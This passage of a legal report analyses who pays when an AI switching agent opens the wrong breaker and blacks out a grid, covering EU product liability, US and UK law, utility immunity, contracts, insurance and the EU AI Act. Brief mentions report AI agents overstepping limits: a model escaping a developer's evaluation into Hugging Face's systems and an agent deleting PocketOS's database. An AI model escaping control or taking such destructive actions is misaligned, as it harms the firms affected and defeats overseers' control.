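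It is less clear how safe the public is entitled to expect a switching agent to be. If courts compare the agent with a competent human controller, any mistake that no such controller would make looks like a defect. If they look at its overall record instead, an agent that causes fewer outages than people do might be safe enough even though it sometimes fails badly. The directive does not specify which approach to use, and no court has yet applied it to an agent. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a software version are identical, so one finding of defect could affect every utility that runs that version.

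The three possible causes of the outage would lead to different results under this test. If the integrator's software mislabelled a switch, that is a straightforward defect. A bad inference from correct information is probably a defect in both the model and the agent. If the distributor supplied an out-of-date diagram, the integrator could argue that its product worked properly and the data was wrong. The resident might reply that out-of-date diagrams are foreseeable, and that a safe agent would check the diagram against live sensor readings before opening a switch.

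A manufacturer's responsibility continues after the sale for as long as it can supply updates. During that time, it cannot argue in its defence that a defect arose later if the cause was its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, and the manufacturer is not liable if the owner failed to install an update it supplied. An integrator that withheld updates to avoid a duty of care in negligence would still be responsible under the directive, because it could have sent them.

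### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 makes this easier by allowing a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to compile new documents from material it already has. Lawyers in the US and England are used to such orders, but they are a considerable change in much of continental Europe. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that Denmark's draft law expressly allows orders for newly compiled documents, while Finland's does not require new material and rules out fines for refusing.

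The directive's duty to disclose applies to the parties to the lawsuit, and disclosure by third parties is left to national law. This is a weakness in infrastructure cases because the distributor holds the switching logs and the network diagram but is usually not a defendant in a product claim.

Article 10 then allows courts to presume certain facts, unless the defendant disproves them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible example in the outage |
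|---|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | Defect | The integrator withholds its test records |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The agent lacks logging that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | Defect | An agent told to restore power cuts it off |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | Appliances burn out after faulty switching |
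| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody outside the developer can explain the model's inference |

The last presumption matters most for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, along with cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant does not need to explain how the system works or why that makes proof hard, but must still show that a defect or the causal link is likely. This is a large concession to claimants in countries where judges normally require a high degree of probability.

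The presumption of obvious malfunction is less certain to apply. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. The integrator would argue that the malfunction was not obvious, because its agent opened exactly the breaker that the diagram indicated.

National laws may differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which could make the last presumption easier to use there. Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits this, because it generally forbids states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules. Faegre Drinker also warns of forum shopping, in which claimants choose the country with the most favourable rules.

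### Defences and limits on contracts

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. Two of them seem especially relevant to agents.

The first defense protects a component maker if the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from the integrator's instructions. A developer would rely on it often, arguing that its model was sound and that the integrator had connected it to breakers without adequate checks. If the integrator did leave out a basic check, the developer would have a strong case.

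The other is the development risk defence, which applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the manufacturer knew. An integrator might argue that no test could have revealed the inference that led its agent to the wrong breaker. But researchers and developers already know that such models sometimes draw bad inferences and take drastic actions, so a court could well decide that the defect was discoverable. The defence also becomes harder to use over time, because knowledge gained while the manufacturer still controls the product also counts. Member states may exclude the defence, as Finland plans to do. Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

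If the agent was defective, a third party's contribution to the damage, such as an out-of-date diagram from the distributor, does not reduce the integrator's liability to the resident. The same applies if a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the agent defective. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the award. If the developer is also liable, it and the integrator would be jointly and severally liable for the resident's €0.3m.

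Under Article 15, a manufacturer cannot limit or exclude this liability to an injured person by contract, and national law cannot cap it. Firms can still agree among themselves who bears the final cost. For instance, an integrator can waive its right to recover compensation from a small software company. The victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible firm. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

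### What the victims of the outage could recover

These rules are generous to an injured person, but only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, so the rules don't cover most of the €11.8m.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to one resident | €0.3m | Yes |
| Household appliances | €0.5m | Yes, unless the owner used them only for work |
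| The distributor's equipment | €2.0m | No |
| Lost business | €9.0m | No |
| Most that victims could recover | €0.8m | 7% of the total |

The resident can recover medical costs and lost wages. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

The appliances are covered even if each was cheap because, as Gibson Dunn notes, the directive abolishes the old €500 threshold for property damage. Under that threshold, if 2,000 households had each lost a €250 appliance, none could have claimed for it.

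The householders may not need to mention the agent, because electricity is also a product. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator strictly liable for appliances damaged by a surge. The court treated the operator as the manufacturer of the electricity because it had transformed the current to household voltage. On that reasoning, the distributor could be liable for the €0.5m regardless of why the agent acted as it did. The argument probably does not extend to the blackout, since customers who received no electricity did not receive a defective product.

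The distributor cannot recover its €2.0m through a product liability claim because it is a company and because it used the equipment exclusively for professional purposes.

The €9.0m of lost business is pure economic loss, which the recitals exclude. A baker's lost takings are excluded even if she trades under her own name and is therefore a natural person. The directive does cover mixed-use property and the material losses that follow from its destruction, so she would be in a better position if the surge had destroyed a laptop she used both at home and for the bakery.

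The same limits exclude much of the harm that agents might do in other infrastructure. A bank's agent that sends a payment to the wrong account causes only financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries but not for financial loss, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive covers destroyed data unless the data was used for professional purposes, so the deletion of PocketOS's database would not have been covered.

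### Software as a product in the US and the UK

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property but also includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who fell seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, though it suggested that software might count as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm used to assess defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal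 judge in Florida allowed the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot to pursue product claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling came before trial, so it did not decide whether the app was defective, and it does not bind other courts.

A grid agent seems easier to classify as a product than any of these. It causes harm by opening a breaker, which looks much more like a machine operating than like a book or a conversation.

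The resident would then have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design, rarely applies to software, so the claim would probably allege a design defect. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Some states, including California, also let claimants prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect.

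The choice of alternative design could decide the case. If the resident argued that the developer should have trained the model differently, an expert would have to show that the retrained model would have chosen correctly, which may be close to impossible. It would be easier to argue that the integrator should have added a separate check that blocks dangerous switching commands. The parties would then argue about the check's cost and how much risk it removes, much as they would in a negligence case. The court would be judging the agent rather than the integrator's behaviour, as it would in negligence, although in practice the two inquiries can look very similar.

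US law is less restrictive about who may claim. In many states, a business can use product liability to recover for damage to its property other than the defective product. The distributor might therefore be able to claim for its €2.0m of equipment, subject to its contract with the integrator. US law also generally excludes pure economic loss.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general-purpose law, including tort, is as ready for AI as it was for earlier technologies, and that new statutes tend to entrench large companies. The Florida ruling gives this view some support, since a judge adapted existing law without a new statute. But courts take time to settle whether an agent is a product, and until they do, the same agent may be a product in one state and not in another. Some members of Congress want to settle the question by statute.

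The UK still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old directive and defines a product as goods or electricity. The Act probably covers an agent installed in a physical breaker controller, as part of the controller, but probably not the same agent delivered through the cloud. It is hard to see why the injured resident's rights should depend on how the integrator delivers its software. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the point. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Faegre Drinker found no significant progress there by June.

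### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the product directive. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI, without creating strict liability. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under some conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

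The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Axel Voss, the centre-right MEP responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the decision.

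The argument resumed after the agent incidents of summer 2026. In a debate that October, Socialist and Green MEPs called for a new liability law, while the centre-right said Europe needed less regulation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable". Her example supports the product directive, which already treats AI much like a charger, better than it supports the proposal the Commission withdrew.

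Her demand that a new law cover testing and development points to a more serious gap. The product directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service. A model that escapes from a developer's internal evaluation, as OpenAI's did when it entered Hugging Face's systems, may not have reached that stage, and a company whose systems it damages could not claim under the directive anyway. Jahangir (2026) also discusses harm during testing in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a programme with the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei on how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

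Supporters of the withdrawal see a much smaller gap. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, argues that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. The AI Act may well prevent some accidents, but its fines do not compensate victims of the accidents that still happen.

The withdrawn directive would have helped some people the product directive leaves out, though perhaps fewer than its defenders suggest. If the bakery had sued the distributor for deploying the agent carelessly, it might have obtained the switching logs more easily and had less to prove about causation. But national law would still have determined whether it could recover a day's lost trade.

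## Who pays for an outage: legal limits, contracts and insurance

A court could find both the distributor and the integrator at fault for the wrong-breaker outage and still make them pay only a small part of the €11.8m. Most of that sum is lost trade, for which the law usually allows no compensation. Utilities also have extra protection from liability, and the firms' contracts limit what they can recover from one another. Insurance used to pay part of the rest, but some insurers are now withdrawing cover for AI.

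### Lost trade without physical damage

A bakery that lost a day's takings in an outage would be subject to the economic loss rule, under which a careless party generally owes nothing for financial losses that do not result from injury or property damage.

The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972). Contractors digging up a road in Birmingham cut a cable, and a steel factory lost power for 14 hours. Its staff had to pour half-finished metal out of the furnace before it solidified, which cost the factory £368 in damaged metal and £400 in profit on that batch. The factory also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches it had no power to melt. The contractors admitted carelessness, but the court made them pay only the £768 lost on the batch in the furnace.

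Lord Denning acknowledged that this was a policy choice. He reasoned that everyone runs the risk of a power cut and that the losses are usually small, widely spread and hard to verify, so the community should bear them rather than one contractor. Most people, he said, do more work the next day, which he called "a healthy attitude which the law should encourage". Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented, pointing out that the £1,767 was just as direct and foreseeable a result of the carelessness as the £400.

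Denning's argument fits the wrong-breaker outage fairly well. Averaged over 60,000 customers, €9.0m is only €150 each, although a few factories would probably account for much of it. The argument is less convincing for a cloud or payments failure that lasts for days, because businesses can't recover a week's lost sales by working late.

German courts reach a similar result. In 1977 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) dismissed a claim by a business whose 1,385 employees stood idle for 32 minutes after a mechanical digger hit a cable. The claim failed even though the contractor's clerk of works had been told before the work started that the cable was vital to the business and that any digging near it must be done by hand. By the same reasoning, a factory would not gain a claim just by warning an integrator about a particular breaker.

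A months-long gas leak near Los Angeles drove away the customers of local businesses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence because none of them alleged injury or property damage. US states draw the boundaries of this economic loss rule differently, and Farnsworth, in *The Economic Loss Rule*, calls its growth both the most important and the most confusing recent development in American tort law. French courts are more willing to compensate purely financial loss if it is certain and direct.

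### Why utilities rarely pay for blackouts

US utilities have further protection in their tariffs, the prices and terms of service that a regulator approves. Many tariffs make the utility liable only for wilful misconduct or gross negligence, a much more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake.

Con Edison, the New York utility, had a tariff limiting its liability when most of the city lost power for 25 hours in July 1977. In a case brought by a grocery chain, Food Pageant, a jury found the company grossly negligent. After lightning hit the system, an employee had failed to follow instructions to shed load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the network running. The company's staffing decisions also counted against it. Because of the gross negligence finding, customers could recover damages despite the tariff.

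Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant in Queens, fell on dark basement stairs during a city-wide blackout. He was going to the basement for water because the blackout had stopped his building's electric pump. Strauss bought electricity from Con Edison for his apartment, but his landlord was the customer for the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals held that Con Edison owed him no duty there, because it saw no other workable way to limit liability for such a blackout. Judge Meyer dissented, arguing that the company should first have to show that such claims would cripple it, since it could ask its regulator for higher rates. He also thought it perverse that a utility should owe each victim less because it had hurt more people.

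Under New York's rules, the resident in the wrong-breaker case could sue the distributor if she was its customer at the place where she was hurt and could prove gross negligence, but a dinner guest with the same injury probably could not. An agent might also make gross negligence harder to prove. The Food Pageant jury could blame an employee who disregarded instructions, but if an agent failed to shed load, the claimant would have to find an extreme failure by management, such as leaving nobody on shift who could override the agent.

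The Texas Supreme Court's *Case Summaries* (2023) records the court's decision that the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has sovereign immunity, which shields a state from most lawsuits, because it works under the control of the state's utility commission. Four justices disagreed. The decision arose from disputes over payments and supply forecasts, but its reasoning also covers blackouts. In February 2021 a winter storm caused days of blackouts in Texas. More than 240 people died, and some estimates put the damage above $300 billion, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Texas Grid Operator Immune From Entrust Gross Negligence Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a bankruptcy judge applied the immunity to a claim that ERCOT had been grossly negligent during the storm.

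Texas distributors do not have ERCOT's immunity, so they relied on other defences. In *In re Oncor Elec. Delivery Co*, companies that had cut off customers on ERCOT's orders to save the grid argued that they owed no duty in such an emergency and that their tariff protected them. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court found the customers' claims inadequate but let them plead gross negligence again (Osibamowo, 2025, *Texas Supreme Court partly sides with Oncor, other utilities in lawsuits*). In March 2026 the court ended the suits against power generators without giving reasons.

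If ERCOT's own AI agent blacked out a city, ERCOT's immunity would prevent the victims from suing it. They could sue the firm that built the agent, which would probably not share that immunity, but the economic loss rule would block most of their claims.

### What European customers receive for lost supply

Many European countries give customers a fixed payment for a long outage without requiring them to prove fault or loss. EU law requires electricity contracts to state any compensation for poor service, but national rules set the amounts.

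In Great Britain, a distributor normally has 12 hours to restore supply before it owes customers a payment, or 24 hours if the fault affects 5,000 customers or more. Sweden's payments also start at 12 hours and are a share of the customer's yearly network charge. Customers in either country would receive nothing for a five-hour outage. The Dutch threshold is four hours, and a typical household receives about €35. If all 60,000 customers were Dutch households, the distributor would owe about €2.1m, more than the combined cost of the injury and the ruined appliances. None of these schemes is designed to match a business's actual losses.

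Germany's connection rules are more generous to businesses on the low-voltage network. These businesses can claim purely financial loss from the network operator if it was grossly negligent, which courts presume unless the operator proves otherwise. The operator pays at most €5,000 to each customer. Its total liability for the event is also limited according to its size, to €2m if it serves between 25,001 and 100,000 users and €8m if it serves more than a million.

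A small German distributor might therefore have to pay €2.0m of the €9.0m in lost trade unless it could show that its decisions about the agent were not grossly negligent. That is difficult if it cannot reconstruct what the agent read and did. The contractor with the digger was in a better position in 1977 because the presumption applies only to network operators.

### Contracts between developer, integrator and operator

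Firms that deal with each other can agree in advance who bears a financial loss. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that the chain of contracts will often matter more than any other part of the law when AI causes a commercial loss. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) illustrates this with a retailer whose AI system underestimates Christmas demand and costs it millions in sales. The retailer could try to recover the loss from the application's supplier or the model's developer, but its chances depend heavily on which of them it has a contract with and on the terms.

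Contracts divide the losses from an outage mainly through three kinds of term. A liability cap sets the most that one firm can owe the other, and business software contracts often set it at the fees for the previous 12 months. An exclusion removes liability for a type of loss, typically lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other firm's losses from a particular risk, such as a lawsuit by a third party.

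Suppose the integrator's contract with the distributor caps the integrator's liability at €1.0m. The integrator pays the developer €80,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. A bad inference by the model wrecks €2.0m of the distributor's equipment, and the distributor claims for the damage. The integrator pays €1.0m, recovers €80,000 from the developer and loses €920,000 because of a failure inside a model it could not inspect.

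Integrators are the "squeezed middle" that A&O Shearman's lawyers described. A large distributor can insist on a high liability cap because integrators compete for its business, while a developer with thousands of customers has little reason to change its standard terms for one of them.

Claims from outside the contract chain increase what the integrator may have to pay, because these contracts do not limit what the firms owe the injured resident. If she sued the developer over a defective model, and the integrator had agreed to indemnify the developer against claims about the integrator's product, the developer could recover the cost from the integrator.

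The law limits how far a contract can exclude or cap liability. English law does not let a business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, and most other exclusions in its standard terms have to be reasonable. German courts will not enforce standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. US courts are more willing to enforce what companies agreed to, but many also refuse to apply a liability cap when the party it protects was grossly negligent.

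### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

The largest recent test of such a cap involved a defective software update, not an AI agent. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update has something in common with an agent's actions, because it changed critical systems at once and nobody at the affected companies approved it.

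Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Delta sued in Georgia that October. CrowdStrike filed its own lawsuit, blaming Delta's negligence for the scale of the cancellations. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both said Delta had outdated IT systems and had refused offers of help. An expert quoted by Security Management expected that contractual caps might leave Delta with a "nominal victory" worth less than its legal fees.

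In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to proceed, including the claim of gross negligence, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, the judge also let Delta pursue a claim of computer trespass, though the contract and Georgia law limit the damages available. A judge assumes at this stage that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. No court is known to have decided that question by December 2026, more than two years after the outage. US authorities have ended their investigation of Delta, as iTnews' *US closes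 probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports.

Delta's best argument is that CrowdStrike skipped an easy and obvious test. A distributor could make a similar argument against an integrator that never tested its agent on a simulated network. The argument would be harder to make about an agent that errs once in a thousand runs, because even a hundred test runs would probably have found nothing wrong.

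### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. An insurer may still have to pay for a risk that its policy does not exclude, which insurers call "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are now moving to explicit terms, which sometimes cover AI but more often exclude it.

Standard exclusions for generative AI became available in the US in January 2026. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes policy forms for much of the industry. Insurers can choose whether to add them.

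| ISO form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Injury and property damage |

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, defines generative AI as a trained machine-learning system that can "create content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model falls within that definition. The Xinchang dispatch agent, which learned by trial and reward, is less certain to fall within it because an insurer would have to argue that a switching command is a "response". An ordinary protection relay falls outside the definition because it is not trained on data.

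These exclusions matter most to integrators because they remove cover for injuries and property damage, the losses that product liability law makes integrators pay for. They have less effect on cover for lost business, which general liability policies rarely included unless the loss followed physical damage.

Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use the forms. In July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. She expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, argued that underwriters who could not exclude AI might refuse to insure some businesses. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an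 "absolute" exclusion for almost any use of AI, which applies to its policies for directors and for professional errors. An integrator would normally claim on its professional errors policy if the distributor sued over a financial loss.

Insurers may be withdrawing cover for grid agents mainly because of lawsuits over chatbots and training data, rather than claims about infrastructure. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and McMullin says most have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

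A business that loses power can also claim on its own insurance. Jones Day (2026) suggest that cyber or property policies may still cover business interruption involving AI. The bakery may not be covered, however, because property policies that cover a loss of supply often require physical damage to the utility's equipment and a waiting period of several hours, and cyber policies often exclude failures of public utilities. Large companies also have to argue about such cover. United Airlines' cyber insurer has told a federal court that it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

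### Policies written for AI agents

A few insurers, by contrast, sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that can pay when a system performs worse than it did at first. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting claims. An agent that opens one wrong breaker after a year of correct operation might show no such decline, so an electricity distributor would need different wording to cover that error.

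The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, focuses on agents and links its insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. The standard requires quarterly outside testing, restrictions on unsafe tool use, logs of the system's actions, and a plan for handling failures. For the distributor, the restrictions on tool use would probably matter most, because an agent that cannot open a breaker feeding a hospital without a second check is a better risk to insure, whatever the quality of its model.

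Conditions like these could make an insurer a kind of private safety inspector, but only if it knows which controls prevent losses. Fire insurers learned this from many thousands of fires. Insurers of AI agents have had little time to learn it, and most of their customers run chatbots and office software, which provide little evidence of how often an agent would misread a network diagram.

### When many operators run the same model

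Insurers can pay one customer's claim because most of the others have no claim that year. If many operators rely on the same model, one bad update could cause failures at all of them at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 distributors, each with a 2% yearly chance of an €11.8m outage, and pays the full loss. It expects two outages a year, costing €23.6m. If the outages are independent, €70.8m, enough for six of them, will cover the claims in more than 99% of years. Now suppose the distributors all use AI agents built on the same model, and the only risk is a 2% yearly chance that a flaw makes all 100 fail together. The expected cost is still €23.6m a year, but in one year out of 50 the insurer owes €1.18bn, almost 17 times the €70.8m.

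Premiums that match the expected cost would not build such a reserve in time, so the insurer would have to hold far more capital, limit what it pays, or exclude failures with a common cause. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. Distributors have different networks, permissions and safeguards, so the same flaw would not open the wrong breaker everywhere. But the CrowdStrike outage shows how far one supplier's mistake can spread. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft about $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. The US created a pooled industry fund for nuclear accidents,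 which pose a similar problem.

### Where the €11.8m ends up

The final bill for the wrong breaker depends on the cause. The table below uses the contract caps from the earlier example and assumes that the outage is in a country that follows the economic loss rule and requires no compensation for a five-hour cut. The distributor is careless about its diagram in the first scenario and blameless in the other two. The integrator has no insurance for AI but can afford to pay, which many small firms could not.

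| Who finally bears the loss | Out-of-date diagram | Mislabelled switch | Bad inference by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €0 | €0 | €0.08m |
| Integrator | €0 | €1.80m | €1.72m |
| Distributor and its insurers | €2.80m | €1.00m | €1.00m |
| Businesses that lost trade | €9.00m | €9.00m | €9.00m |
| Total | €11.80m | €11.80m | €11.80m |

If the fault was in the diagram, the distributor pays €0.3m for the injury and €0.5m for the appliances, and no one else is liable for the €2.0m loss of its own equipment. If the integrator mislabelled a switch, it owes the resident and the householders €0.8m for a defective agent. It also owes the distributor €1.0m under the contract, and the distributor or its property insurer bears the other €1.0m of the equipment loss.

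A fault in the model hardly changes those figures. The developer repays the integrator €80,000, less than 1% of the total, assuming its liability cap applies to everything the integrator claims. The resident and the householders could instead sue the developer for the whole €0.8m, which the developer would bear unless the integrator had agreed to indemnify it.

The businesses lose €9.0m in every column, regardless of who was careless. In Germany, a small distributor that could not disprove gross negligence would bear up to €2.0m of that loss. It could not recover the money from the integrator, because the equipment claim had already used up the integrator's €1.0m liability cap.

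The distributor may also pass on some of its share. Regulators set what distributors can charge, and if the regulator lets the distributor include repairs and higher insurance premiums, its customers will pay for them. The bakery would then lose its day's trade and also pay part of the repair bill.

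## The EU AI Act's duties for AI in critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates regulatory accountability, whereas the payments in the last section all go to someone who has suffered a loss. The Act is a product safety law, and its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties for critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027, so neither the distributor nor the integrator could be in breach of them if the wrong-breaker outage happened today.

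### Whether a switching agent is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers "safety components in the management and operation of" critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 2 does not list payment systems, though credit scoring appears elsewhere in the annex.

An AI system that shuts down an overheating transformer is clearly a safety component. The distributor's agent is harder to classify, because its job is to run the grid rather than protect it.

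Article 3 currently defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The integrator sells its agent to restore supply, so the agent does not meet the first condition. It probably meets the second, because a switching mistake can burn out appliances or energise a line that people are repairing.

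Recital 55 of the Act supports a narrower reading. It describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". One of its examples is the fire alarm controls in a cloud computing centre, which an agent that operates a network does not much resemble. However, a recital cannot override an article, and the agent is not strictly necessary if a distributor can still switch lines by hand. The narrower reading would also have the odd result that giving an AI system more of the grid's operation could take it outside the high-risk rules.

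The 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, only partly settle what counts as a safety component. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so an integrator cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by marketing its agent as "grid optimisation".

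### The Commission's draft guidelines

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on these definitions. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission accepts that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make a system a safety component. But the infrastructure chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is stricter. It covers only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and excludes those that merely optimise its operation. This could exclude an agent whose typical mistake causes a blackout, since a blackout interrupts a service but often causes no physical damage.

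The Commission's examples are more helpful to someone arguing that the agent is high-risk.

| High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|
| A system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights | A traffic analysis platform that does not itself trigger changes |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Anomaly detection that warns a grid control room of a likely outage |
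| A pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | A tool that forecasts electricity demand |

The traffic-light system is the closest match for a switching agent, because it operates the junctions as well as making them safer. The Commission excluded the outage-warning tool because it does not act by itself and a false warning does not cause an outage. Neither reason applies to the distributor's agent, which acted by itself and caused an outage, and this also suggests that the agent is high-risk. Still, the two anomaly-detection examples are hard to tell apart, so a firm would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

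Under the draft, having an employee supervise the agent does not change its classification. If several linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, authorities should assess them as one system, so the integrator could not avoid the high-risk rules by selling a "planning" agent and a "switching" agent separately.

The Commission's draft also treats a system as high-risk under point 2 only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has designated under a separate directive on resilience. A small distributor without that status could run the same agent on the same kind of breaker outside the high-risk rules. The integrator may not know which of its customers have been designated, since they need not disclose it. The Commission answers that integrators can comply voluntarily and that buyers can demand compliance in their contracts.

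McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls these combined conditions a "narrow gateway". A court might reject the designation condition, because the Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which depends on whether an asset is necessary for an essential service and does not mention designation.

The Commission has promised the final guidelines for the end of 2026, but they will not be binding. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, still expects authorities to start from them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Until it does, an integrator selling an agent whose switching can injure people would be wise to assume that the agent is high-risk.

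### What the integrator and the distributor must do

The integrator sells the agent under its own name, so it is the provider and has most of the duties. The distributor is the deployer.

| Subject | Integrator (provider) | Distributor (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the agent's life | Follow the instructions, and suspend use if the agent becomes dangerous |
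| Data | Train and test with relevant, representative data | Supply relevant, representative input data, as far as it controls the data |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging, and keep any logs it controls | Keep any logs it controls |
| Human oversight | Design the agent so that people can monitor, override and stop it | Assign trained people who have the authority to step in |
| Performance | Declare the agent's accuracy and make it robust against faults | Monitor the agent and tell the integrator about risks |

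The integrator must set metrics and probability thresholds in advance and test the agent against them. For example, it might allow no more than one wrong switching command in 10,000 simulated faults. The Act does not specify the limit. An outside body does not have to check it either, because providers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance before they attach the CE mark, the EU's label for products that meet its rules.

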